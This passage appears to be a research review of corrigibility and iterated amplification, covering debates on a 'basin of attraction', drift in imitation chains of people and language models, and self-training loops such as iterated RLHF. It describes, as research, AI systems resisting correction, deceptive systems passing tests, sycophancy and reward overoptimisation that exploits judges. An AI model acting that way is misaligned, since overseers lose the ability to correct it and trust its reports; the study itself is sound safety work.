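Two defences from earlier sections, voting and splitting up inputs, treat each copy as either good or bad, which makes sense only if a slightly bad copy corrects itself. Christiano says the basin of attraction lets him think of failures as separate events. He also concedes that his argument isn't formal and that some small changes to a mind would still push it out of the basin. Designers would have to set up training so that the likely successors stay inside it.

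The argument also assumes that training has produced an act-based agent. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) expresses doubt about iterated amplification as a way to build such an agent, but not about the goal itself. A commenter on *Corrigibility* similarly didn't see why a model trained by imitation to match the overseer's answers would also share the motives behind them.

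### Repair against new error

The basin argument is a claim about rates, which a simple model can illustrate. The model and its numbers come from no source. Let d be the distance between what the system aims at and what the overseer wants. In each round, the system and its overseer repair a share r of the distance, and training adds a new error e:

d′ = (1 − r)d + e.

The distance shrinks whenever the amount repaired, rd, exceeds e, and it settles at e/r. If r is 0, nothing pulls the system back, as in Rade's random walk. Beyond the edge of a basin, the system no longer cooperates with repairs. In the table, r is 0.2 up to a distance of 0.3 and 0 beyond it.

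| Round | e = 0.02, start at 0.05 | e = 0.02, start at 0.25 | e = 0.08, start at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.220 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.177 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.161 | 0.257 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.149 | 0.285 |
| 6 | 0.087 | 0.139 | 0.308 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.131 | 0.388 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.116 | 0.628 |

With the smaller error, both systems approach a distance of 0.1. Neither reaches zero, because each round adds a new error. With the larger error, the system would settle at 0.4, but it crosses the edge of the basin in round six and then moves away by 0.08 every round. Until then, each increase is smaller than the one before, so a developer plotting the distance would think the drift was levelling off. A system resting at 0.1 can also leave the basin in a single round, if that round adds an error of more than 0.22.

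The human overseer takes part in every round of iterated amplification, which gives the process one source of correction that doesn't come from the previous model. Her own judgment can drift too, but she doesn't inherit the model's errors through its weights.

The error e belongs to the whole amplified system, and it may be much larger than the error of one copy. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as the person, but he doesn't accept that a large group of imperfect imitations keeps whatever alignment its members have. If he is right, e could be too large even if distillation is very accurate, because the slight flaws of many copies combine in the group's answer. Christiano replies that the group doesn't have to match the human exactly as long as it remains corrigible, which depends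 on repair keeping ahead of the group's error.

### Staying corrigible and becoming corrigible

In an online debate about the basin, one participant noticed that people were defending two claims as if they were one. The stability claim is that a corrigible system won't drift away, because it will notice and correct any loss of corrigibility. The breadth claim is that a partly corrigible system will help its overseers make it fully corrigible.

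Breadth is harder to establish, because it requires that there be no other stable points nearby where a system with a half-right idea of "do what the overseer wants" would get stuck. The participant who separated the claims thought there were probably many such points. Rohin Shah, who defended the basin, replied that an intelligent agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach the complete one. He would worry if developers got the definition wrong in a million different ways, but he saw no reason to expect that.

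A critic answered with the example of an agent whose goal is to do whatever its supervisor wants, unless this would drive Amazonian frogs to extinction. The exception will almost never matter, so the agent's behaviour looks more than 99.9% corrigible. But if the supervisor tries to remove the exception, the agent will work against her. What matters is whether the agent accepts correction, and by that measure it may not be corrigible at all. The critic agreed that some definition of "95% corrigible" would make Shah's claim true, and thought finding one would be extremely useful.

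### Does corrigibility survive learning?

The same critic also rejected the stability claim. If developers could measure corrigibility perfectly, they could use that measure in training to keep the system corrigible however much it changed. But a corrigible system and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons, so a training score based on actions can be the same for both. Stability then depends on the system monitoring itself, which requires it to understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to correct any drift away from it. Learning could weaken any of these, and it could damage the monitoring and the motive at the same time.

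The critic told an admittedly anthropomorphic story to show how this might happen. An AI system studies psychology and realizes how much its supervisor cares about her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. It then decides that if the supervisor ever tried to hurt the friend, it would refuse to help, though only in that case. The system is no longer corrigible, even though it never held a false belief or set out to change its goals.

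Shah replied that a list of a million ways to drift isn't decisive if a single reason rules them all out, just as one proof rules out every answer to 1 + 1 except 2. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but glasses mostly survive because people choose how to handle them. He argued that an intelligent system would likewise choose changes that keep its goals intact. He also thought the story described a problem with any goal. A system trained to make money might decide to enjoy its work to be more productive, and end up working for nothing.

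The critic agreed that the problem was general, but said that people invoke the basin as though it solved the problem. He also agreed that a more intelligent system would be better at keeping its goals stable. But it would need to learn to do so before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and making AI systems more capable doesn't by itself change which comes first. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano discusses a similar worry of Yudkowsky's, that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, so it would never be a separate principle for the system to reconsider.

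One remedy from the debate is to store an early version of the mind and wake it from time to time to inspect its successor and undo harmful changes. In iterated amplification, a model from an early round could do this. It wouldn't have drifted, but it might not understand what a much more capable successor was doing.

### When the visible faults run out

Repair also requires someone to notice the problem. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. The builder finds and fixes leaks and excess drag and soon has a ship that passes every test, but the customer wants one that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To promise that, the builder needs a theory of waves, rust and human error, because the lake can't produce the relevant failures.

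The hard test for an AI system comes after it has run perhaps ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen argues that a nearly aligned system's tendency to correct itself won't help much here, because the system, like its developers, can only guess how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met. He gives the example of a person with a habit that pleases parents and teachers. The person doesn't know whether they endorse the habit until they examine it. Developers can also make matters worse, because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train on examples of it, which may remove the evidence but leave the cause in place.

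In the recursion, the repair rate therefore applies only to the visible part of the distance. Suppose that a quarter of the 0.02 added in each round is invisible and always pushes in the same direction. The visible part settles at 0.075, so the developers see a small, steady error. Meanwhile, the invisible part grows by 0.005 per round, and the system leaves the basin after about 45 rounds.

Some readers of the essay thought Gillen had left out a middle stage. One argued that corrigibility would be most useful just as the system entered new conditions, when it could notice unintended changes in itself and report them. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected most changes to be abrupt, since someone who sees that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. The reader replied that people often keep such habits for years, and people who lose their religion commonly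 go through stages of doubt. Gillen granted that the comparison was decent and that overseers might sometimes catch a change in progress.

Another reader argued that the repair rate should rise with capability, because a more capable system can do more of the work, and that the process converges as long as the humans and the system together make progress on average. This assumes the system wants to help, but Gillen is worried about errors that change what it wants. The two also disagreed about systems that defer because they are unsure what people value. Gillen argued that such a system has less reason to defer as it learns, so r would fall towards zero. The reader thought a good reasoner would always reconsider after a surprising correction, just as people would rethink astronomy if the sun stopped rising in the east.

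Gillen agrees that better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds, but he thinks the benefit soon levels off. He judges that iterating towards corrigibility with current methods is almost certain to fail. He based this estimate on a list of flaws that could pass every test, and he admits that this method can overstate the risk if the flaws are far-fetched. Another commenter argued that a long list of events that could reveal bad motives matters only if the system is likely to have bad motives in the first place. Gillen replied that training leaves many features of a system undetermined, so he thinks the system is unlikely to start without such flaws.

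### Harms revises his proposal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, had built a proposal on the idea that Gillen was criticizing. Harms argued in 2024 that an almost corrigible system would help its makers correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) presents the proposal as a vision for large general-purpose models, in which corrigibility would be an AI system's only goal. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, other approaches treat corrigibility as a limit on some further goal, such as improving the world, and that goal gives the system reasons to resist being shut down.

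In 2025 Harms published three corrections. One concerned a formula meant to measure how much power a person has over an AI system. It takes how well things go when the person's choice reflects a given set of values and subtracts how well they go, by the same values, when the choice reflects a different set. Harms realized that a system could raise its score by making the subtracted outcome as bad as possible. Because the subtracted case is the ordinary one, in which people act on the values they actually have, the formula would reward the system for ruining the world. None of the researchers who had read the proposal seemed to have noticed the problem.

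The other two corrections concern the basin, and Harms credits conversations with Gillen for both. First, the basin picture measures how close a system is to perfect corrigibility, but it doesn't measure how much developers would have to change the system to get there. A system could be very nearly corrigible while the only fully corrigible design has an entirely different architecture, so being close doesn't show that small adjustments could finish the job. Second, Harms now expects developers to stop finding faults long before the system is robust, unless they have a much better theory of how minds work. He still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, since a near miss seems more likely to be recoverable.

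A commenter on the corrections suggested that small updates might be enough if developers didn't push a system's capabilities too far. They also worried about sycophancy, because flattering the overseer will often earn slightly more reward than honesty, so each update would push the system towards the edge. They thought iterated amplification might make the stable outcome more likely, but didn't explain how.

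Ordinary training adds its own pressures. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* argues that developers will probably train the first dangerous AI system to predict text, then to answer questions, and then to work as a programmer or remote employee. Corrigibility training would be one influence among several, and a system trained only for corrigibility might do nothing.

*Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026) defends the proposal by arguing that corrigibility in Harms's sense is enough to keep an AI system permanently aligned with the person it serves. It sets aside how hard it would be to make the system corrigible, which is the subject of Gillen's objection.

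### Do human values have a basin too?

If the basin around corrigibility is real and broad, the system converges on what the overseer wants, including any errors in her judgment. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai points out that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent, which may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values. For example, she may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology or have no interest in arguments against her beliefs. For the pair to converge on her true values, human values would need their own basin of attraction.

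Dai added that if human values do have a broad basin of attraction, a system that learned them directly but with small errors would also recover, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage. He suggested that people persuaded by Christiano's argument, including himself, should pay more attention to other approaches.

One reply was that the basin is probably narrow in some directions and wide in others. A system that tried to work out values as people do, and checked its own reasoning, might remove mistakes faster than it added them, which is the same condition as in the recursion, applied to moral reasoning. The reply depends on people being careful, and Dai doubted that they would be. He estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full time on the relevant questions for AI, and called that a generous overestimate.

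Another commenter argued that corrigibility keeps mistakes reversible, whereas a system that learns values directly might lock in its best guess. Dai didn't think corrigibility gave much protection against lock-in, because an overseer who avoids criticism could lock in her own mistakes. Dai also thought developers might at least be able to inspect the attitudes a value-learning system had acquired.

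The system may also have several states it could settle into, as with Ana and Ben's models. The overseer's opinions change the system and the system changes the society that forms her opinions, so a third commenter thought it would be astonishing if the process had only one outcome. Each step could seem reasonable to the people alive at the time and still lead to a result that people today would reject, such as a population that does nothing but stimulate the pleasure centres of its brains. In 2018, a reader of *Corrigibility* had raised the same possibility, describing a series of actions that the overseer approves one by one and that ends in catastrophe. Nobody starts a repair in such a case because nobody objects. As a tie-breaker between possible paths, the third commenter suggested preferring the one on which people could still survive as hunter-gatherers. That would exclude the pleasure-seekers,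 but it wouldn't settle most moral disagreements.

### What would count as evidence

Experimenters could test the recursion directly by planting the same flaw, such as a tendency to undervalue night riders, at different strengths in several copies of a model, then running several rounds with overseers who don't know about it. If there is a basin, the flaw should shrink from every starting strength up to some limit. A comparison run in which the model is not allowed to comment on its own training would show how much of the correction comes from the model and how much from the overseers. A flaw that grew from a small start, or settled at a level the model defended, would be evidence against a basin.

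Even a good result would not answer Gillen's objection, because he expects a capable system that isn't corrigible to recognize such a test and pass it. Experimenters could partly answer him by repeating the test with more capable models and in conditions further from training. The evidence for the basin would weaken if models reported fewer of their planted flaws as they became more capable.

The two sides would also need to agree in advance on how to read the results. One commenter complains that pessimists treat every AI system that is hard to steer as confirmation of their views, and don't revise those views when the difficulty turns out to have an ordinary, easily fixed cause.

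According to Wiblin, essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers have tested Harms's version of the idea. In the closest experiments, Roe, Vo and their colleagues tracked planted traits through chains of models, but they didn't ask the models to look for the traits or help remove them. The results therefore show how traits fade or grow without repair. Experimenters testing the idea would also have to examine the models' internals, because a planted trait can persist after it stops showing in their answers.

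## What do chains of imitation preserve and lose?

If neither the overseer nor the model corrects errors, iterated amplification becomes a chain of copies, in which each model learns only from what the previous one produced. Psychologists have studied such transmission chains since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which one person studied a story or picture and reproduced it from memory, the next person did the same with that reproduction, and so on. Bartlett concluded that the reproductions moved towards the participants' biases. His evidence was loose, because stories are hard to measure and he had no independent record of those biases.

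### Why the first teacher stops mattering

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a mathematical version of this conclusion while studying how languages change. Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner gives every hypothesis a prior probability, which stands for everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, from memory limits to earlier experience. All learners have the same prior, and each does three things:

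1. It receives data d from the previous learner.
2. It works out the posterior probability of each hypothesis, P(h|d), which is proportional to P(d|h)P(h), and picks a hypothesis at random with those probabilities.
3. It produces new data from the hypothesis it picked.

Every learner uses the same prior P(h), and as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches P(h), whatever the first teacher taught. If the learners at some link already hold hypotheses in proportion to the prior, the data they produce have probability P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h), summed over hypotheses. The next learner then picks h with probability Σ P(h|d)P(d), summed over data, which equals P(h), so the distribution stays the same. The sequence of hypotheses is a Markov chain, meaning that each one depends only on the one before it. Markov chain theory guarantees that the sequence converges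 to this distribution from any start, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

The following example is invented for illustration. A transit planner may follow one of two standards. The equal standard counts all passengers equally and has a prior of 0.9. The night standard gives extra weight to people who travel late and has a prior of 0.1. The first planner holds the night standard. Each later planner learns from one decision by its predecessor, which reflects the predecessor's standard 90% of the time.

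If the decision points to the equal standard, the learner adopts the night standard with probability of only 0.012. If it points to the night standard, evidence of nine to one in favour cancels a prior of nine to one against, and the learner adopts either with probability 0.5. A pupil of a night planner therefore becomes a night planner with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.012, or 0.451. For a pupil of an equal planner the figure is 0.061. If p is the probability that the current learner holds the night standard, the next value is

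p′ = 0.061 + 0.390p.

The probability that the chain holds the night standard is 0.45 after one step, 0.24 after two and 0.15 after three, and it approaches 0.10 as the chain gets longer. The table shows the same calculation for learners who each see more decisions.

| Step | 1 decision | 3 decisions | 5 decisions | 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
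| 10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

Every column would approach 0.10 if the chain ran long enough, but after 50 steps the last column is still at 0.88. More data slows the drift but does not change where it ends, as Griffiths and Kalish also found when they simulated the transmission of small artificial languages. With ten decisions per learner, the chain needs about 230 steps to move halfway to 0.10, so the standard would look stable to a developer who watched it for ten rounds.

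A chain that passes on many separate settings takes longer to lose them all. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography gives an upper bound proportional to n log n generations for n yes-or-no settings. A chain retains the settings indefinitely only if the data are so clear that no learner could mistake one hypothesis for another.

### Learners who choose the likeliest hypothesis

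The theorem depends on learners picking hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior probability. Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis behave differently. They may be the better model of distillation, since Griffiths and Kalish mention that the usual way of training neural networks can be seen as a search for the most probable hypothesis.

In the transit example with one decision per learner, the two standards are exactly tied after a decision that points to the night standard, so a small change in the accuracy of the decisions greatly changes the chain's outcome. If decisions reflect the planner's standard 95% of the time, a learner who maximizes adopts whichever standard the decision suggests. The chain then switches standards in 5% of steps, in either direction, and in the long run spends half its time at each, although the prior favours the equal standard nine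 to one. At 85% accuracy, no single decision can outweigh the prior, so the second planner adopts the equal standard, as does everyone afterwards. Learners who sampled would hold the night standard with a long-run probability of 0.10 in both cases.

Griffiths and Kalish found the same sensitivity in their simulated languages. Each language assigned words to four meanings. In four regular languages, the parts of a word matched the parts of its meaning, and in the other 256 the words were arbitrary. The four regular languages together had half of the prior probability. Learners who sampled spoke a regular language about half of the time. Learners who maximized always spoke a regular language when they saw only one example each. When they saw ten, arbitrary languages appeared for short spells before the chain returned to a regular one.

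Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that transmission can magnify weak biases into strong regularities. In iterated amplification, a preference too slight to show up in a test of one round could therefore decide the outcome of many rounds. An extreme result would not prove that the model started with an extreme bias.

Griffiths and Kalish make two other assumptions that are doubtful for amplification. They assume that each learner knows how its predecessor turns a hypothesis into data, but a model in training doesn't know that a tired overseer produced some of the answers. They also assume that the situations people talk about are independent of the language they speak. Without that assumption, the end point depends on the structure of the world as well as on the prior. In amplification, the subquestions that come up depend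 on what earlier models replied.

### People in the chain

Kalish and Griffiths tested the prediction on people with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky. Their 288 participants, all psychology students, learned how the length of one bar determined the length of another. Each saw 50 pairs with feedback, then predicted the second bar's length for 50 lengths of the first, half of them new. Those predictions became the next person's training data, though participants didn't know their answers would be passed on. The experimenters ran 32 chains of nine people, with eight chains starting from each of four kinds of training pairs: longer goes with longer, longer goes with shorter, a U-shaped curve, and random pairs.

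Earlier studies had shown that people find it easiest to learn the rule that longer goes with longer. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains reached that rule, including most of those that began with its opposite or with noise. Three ended at the opposite rule, and one didn't settle. These exceptions are consistent with the theory, which predicts that a less favoured hypothesis should appear occasionally, but nine generations are too few to measure how often.

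People in that experiment already had a favourite answer, but *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) used material for which people had none. Participants learned an "alien" language that named 27 pictures, each showing a shape in some colour moving in some way. There were four chains of ten people, and the first person in each chain learned random words. Each person saw the words for 14 pictures and then named all 27, and the next person learned from a new selection of 14 of those answers.

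The participants were trying to copy the language exactly, and later generations did so much more accurately. Kirby and colleagues measured copying error on a scale from 0 for identical words to 1 for words with nothing in common, and it fell by an average of 0.75 between the first and last generations. In some chains people named all 27 pictures exactly as their predecessors had, although they had never seen the words for almost half of them. They could do this because the language had shrunk from 27 words to between two and five. One chain ended with a single word for everything that moved sideways, another for everything that moved in a spiral, and a few words for bouncing things according to their shape. The words no longer distinguished colour, and one participant remarked that colour wasn't important to the aliens.

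How closely a student agrees with its teacher can be a misleading measure of distillation. By that measure, the chains improved steadily while the language lost most of its distinctions. If a transit model's answers about 27 kinds of district collapsed into three, the next model would copy them almost perfectly. Like the participant, a newcomer might conclude that the planners had never cared about the differences between districts.

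In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues made one change. If a person had used the same word for several pictures, the next person saw that word with only one of them. The final languages kept between 12 and 23 words, and copying error still fell, by 0.43 on average. In one chain, the words came to have three parts, for colour, shape and movement, so people could build words they had never seen. The participants didn't know about the filter and their task felt the same as before, so the difference in what survived came from the rule for selecting training data. A developer could use this by including in each round's data questions that separate standards they want to keep distinct, such as pairs of transit plans that differ only in their night service.

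### Language models in the chain

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran Bartlett's experiment on language models. A model received a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Its output went to a new instance of the same model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, or 1,800 chains in total. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

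A model's output after one step was a poor predictor of its output after fifty. Models often preserved a text's difficulty in a single step but changed it dramatically over a chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but Llama's text was much less toxic after nine steps. Developers usually evaluate models on single outputs, so they would have picked the model that became more toxic over a long chain.

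Perez and colleagues describe the drift with a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × starting value.

If a chain changes a property of a text from x to I + sx, and s is between −1 and 1, feeding each result into another chain brings the property closer to I/(1 − s). This value is called an attractor, and its strength is 1 − s. For example, if the property is difficulty, measured in years of schooling, and I is 4 and s is 0.6, the attractor is 10 years and its strength is 0.4. A text that starts at 20 years drops to 16 after one chain and 13.6 after two.

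Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. Attractors were strongest when models were told to continue a text and weakest when they were told to rephrase it, so models drifted faster when the task left them more freedom. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of any property, and texts quickly became almost free of it. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, appeared to strengthen the attractors for toxicity and to move the attractor for length towards shorter texts. If more freedom also speeds up drift in the judgments that overseers pass on, answers to an open-ended question about fairness should drift faster than a cost estimate.

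A straight line can have only one resting point, so this method would find a single attractor even if the chains were splitting between two. That may have happened in the two Llama models, where texts ended up in two clusters, one more positive than the other. Averaging the clusters would give a value that describes neither.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied translation, where fidelity is easier to judge. It had models repeatedly translate a text into another language and back, then compared the result with the original. Distortion depended on how similar the intermediate language was to the original language and how common it was in the models' training data. Adding more languages or different models to the chain often made the distortion worse. Using different models helps somewhat when copies vote side by side, because their mistakes overlap less, but in a chain each new model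 can add its own mistakes with no other model to outvote it.

Researchers have also used such chains to estimate a model's prior expectations. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) ran 100 chains with GPT-4 from random starting points. At each step, GPT-4 made a prediction from some data, and that prediction determined the data in the next prompt. The model's weights never changed, so training could not introduce errors. If the model treats examples in a prompt as a Bayesian learner would, the chains should end up sampling from its prior.

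That is a large assumption. Perez and colleagues avoided it by defining attractors without reference to priors, because they doubt that language models have priors in the way people do. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models sample their answers or always choose the best one. A chain converges to the model's prior only if the model samples. A developer who knew how a model answers could run prompt chains, which take little compute, before a round of amplification to see which way its judgments lean. The result would be only a hint, since a model may favour different answers when it learns from a prompt than when it learns through changes to its weights.

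### Passing on unfinished work

The learners in these chains only had to reproduce something, whereas each link in iterated amplification is supposed to make progress on a problem. The closest human equivalent is a relay. The first player works on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then sends an email to a second player, who sees nothing else. New players take over until someone solves the puzzle. Players can write code, suggest approaches, or keep a list of tasks at the top of the email for others to do.

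Ought, a research organisation, used relays to study factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that others solve separately. Its *Factored Cognition* page describes relay programming as an experiment on puzzles like those of Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. According to its *2018 12 31 progress update*, participants in its main app had to answer questions by splitting them into further questions. Ought dropped this rule in the relay app to see what strategies people would come up with on their own.

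*Solving math problems by relay* describes a separate attempt, which the groups found hard and which left the larger question open. Some of the work passed well from one person to the next, such as the clear step of writing a fast primality test for problems about prime numbers. Someone could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, and the next player could use it without knowing the author's reasoning. A half-formed idea about why one approach looked promising is much harder to put into an email. Christiano's voting groups face the same difficulty when they try to turn one agent's private plan into a shared one. In a relay, the loss at least becomes visible when the team eventually fails to find the puzzle's right answer.

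### Distillation as a link in the chain

Without correction, a transmission chain drifts towards whatever its learners adopt most easily. This is a more specific prediction than Rade's random walk. It fits the ten-generation experiment by Vo and colleagues, where a planted liking for owls faded over the generations. Each new student in that experiment started from the original model, which had no such liking. The theory doesn't cover runs in which each model continues from its predecessor's weights, because the prior then changes from round to round. A model that has picked up a trait may learn it more easily the next time. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, traits grew reliably only when models continued from their predecessors' weights.

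The speed of drift depends on the width of the bottleneck, meaning how much data each learner gets. A distilled model sees a huge number of examples overall but may see very few on some topics. A transit model might learn from thousands of questions about construction costs and five about night service. Its judgment of costs would then be far beyond the last column of the table above and its judgment of night service in the third, while the average over all questions would barely change. Standards that rarely apply are therefore likely to drift first.

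Fresh data from the original source change where the chain settles as well as how fast it gets there. In the transit example, if each learner sees one decision by its predecessor and one by the first planner, and weights them equally, the night standard settles at 0.39 instead of 0.10. If each learner sees three decisions by the first planner instead of one, it settles at 0.90. This works only if the source stays the same. In iterated amplification, only what the overseer decides without the model's help counts as fresh. If she builds her answer on the model's subanswers, some of what she adds has already been through the chain.

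Iterated amplification also has an advantage over a game of telephone, where a retelling can't contain more information about the original story than the previous version did. In amplification, the overseer can work things out again. If the model no longer gives the right answer for where the permutation sends 7 after two steps, she can look it up in the table. A round of amplification can restore facts like this because anyone can check them outside the chain. A standard about night buses has no such table, so if the overseer forgets why she held it, she can't recover the reason by recalculating.

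She can also reject an answer. Suppose that in each round of the one-decision example, she has a one in five chance of noticing that the standard has changed and restoring it. The night standard then settles at 0.36. But she is also a learner with her own biases, so every round passes through a person and a model in turn. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites work on chains that mix learners with different biases, in which those with stronger biases influenced the outcome most, though indirectly. A model with a strong bias could therefore influence the standard more than an overseer with mild views about night buses, even though she has the final say in every round.

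Other differences make drift more likely. Kirby's participants named the same 27 pictures in every generation, while amplification moves on to harder questions each time. Each new model has to apply a standard to cases that its first holder never considered, with no earlier answers to copy, and a learner relies most on its prior in those cases.

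## What has happened when language models are trained for many rounds on their own output?

Developers who train a language model on its own output usually filter that output first, unlike learners in a transmission chain, who copy whatever reaches them. The model generates many answers, a judge scores them, and the next model trains on the ones a rule selects. Generating, judging and selecting together serve as an amplification step, because the selected answers are better on average than a single answer from the model. Retraining is the distillation step.

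These self-training loops lack two parts of iterated amplification. They don't split questions into smaller ones, so they mostly teach a model to do reliably what it already gets right in some of its attempts. They also have no overseer answering questions along the way, so the only standard comes from whatever judges the model's outputs. The results depend heavily on this judge, which can be a program that checks answers, a reward model that imitates human ratings, or the model itself.

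### A program that checks answers

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes ReST-EM, an early loop that trained models on their own solutions to maths and programming problems, with a reward function scoring the solutions. The models improved without getting worse at other tasks, but developers had to watch for overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training problems.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) examined what such gains consist of. They trained three open models on common-sense questions, school maths, competition maths and programming. Each model first learned from the solutions in the dataset. In every later round it wrote 50 answers to each training problem, which the researchers marked against an answer key. They compared training on the right answers only, training the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, and alternating between the two. The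 table gives accuracy on school maths after the first round and the best accuracy each method reached later.

| Model | First round | Right answers only | Preferences | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |

In programming, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 4.6 percentage points. Across the tasks, accuracy tended to level off or decline after four or five rounds.

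Wu and colleagues gave the first version of Mistral up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed and later versions had solved. It solved nearly all of them, so the extra rounds of training had mostly made right answers more likely on problems the model could already solve. Both right and wrong answers also became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used.

Wu and colleagues also tested the models trained on school maths on a harder set of algebra problems. Two of the three training methods lowered accuracy on these problems. Preference training raised it, but widened the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest problems. They call this pattern of rising benchmark scores and declining broader abilities "self-improvement reversal".

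One possible reason is that each model learns mostly from problems the previous one could already solve reliably. If a model makes 50 attempts at each problem, a problem it solves 90% of the time adds an average of 45 correct answers to the training data, while one it solves 1% of the time adds an average of 0.5.

*Better, Faster* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its results from training a small Qwen model on medical questions for five rounds. Accuracy rose and then fell with ReST-EM and with an older method, STaR. With the paper's own method, which collects more of the difficult examples, accuracy kept rising through all five rounds, though by less each time.

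In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain both the early gains and the levelling off. They treat each round as training on a limited sample of answers that a checker has accepted. A better model gets more answers accepted, so the next round has more data to learn from, but the improvement eventually saturates. They also prove that moving from easy to hard tasks, as iterated amplification does by design, gives better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture, under conditions on the starting model, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of samples.

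### A learned reward

Most questions have no answer key, so developers often use a reward model as the judge. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, when the reward model stays fixed, the scores it gives almost always keep rising, but by human standards the answers improve only for a while and then often get worse. This is called overoptimisation. Iterated RLHF is meant to limit it by collecting new ratings of the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again.

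*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment that ran iterated RLHF for four rounds. The language model had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters. The researchers could then compare the score the language model was optimising with the "gold" score it was meant to reflect. They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance whichever way the researchers combined the ratings, as long as they restarted the language model each round.

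Three design choices affected the outcome:

- **Ratings.** Training each reward model on all the ratings collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size.
- **Reward models.** Averaging old and new reward models gave about the same results as using the newest alone. Combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.
- **Starting point.** Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was the most reliable choice. A model that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

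Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

The result on starting points agrees with what Roe and colleagues found for planted traits. Restarting requires each new model to relearn everything from the training data. It would still be practical in iterated amplification, where the previous model can keep helping the overseer while a new one learns from their answers.

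These experiments are also a favourable case because the gold judge never changed. An overseer who relies on the current model's subanswers would give less consistent ratings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had predicted that iterated RLHF would reduce one type of overoptimisation, extremal Goodhart, but not another, regressional Goodhart. In extremal Goodhart, training pushes the model towards unusual answers for which the reward model's scores no longer track quality. New ratings help because they cover those answers. In regressional Goodhart, some answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them by chance. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, about half of a high score's lead over the average is error. Further rounds don't remove this error, which may be part of what Wolf and colleagues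 still saw after four rounds.

### The model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate judge. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote answers, scored them itself when prompted, and trained on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds it improved at both following instructions and judging. It beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. Three rounds are too few to show whether such gains last.

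According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of its feedback and leads the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Meta-Rewarding, a later method, therefore gives the model a third role, judging its own judgments. This method has the same limit as Christiano's layered reviews of an argument.

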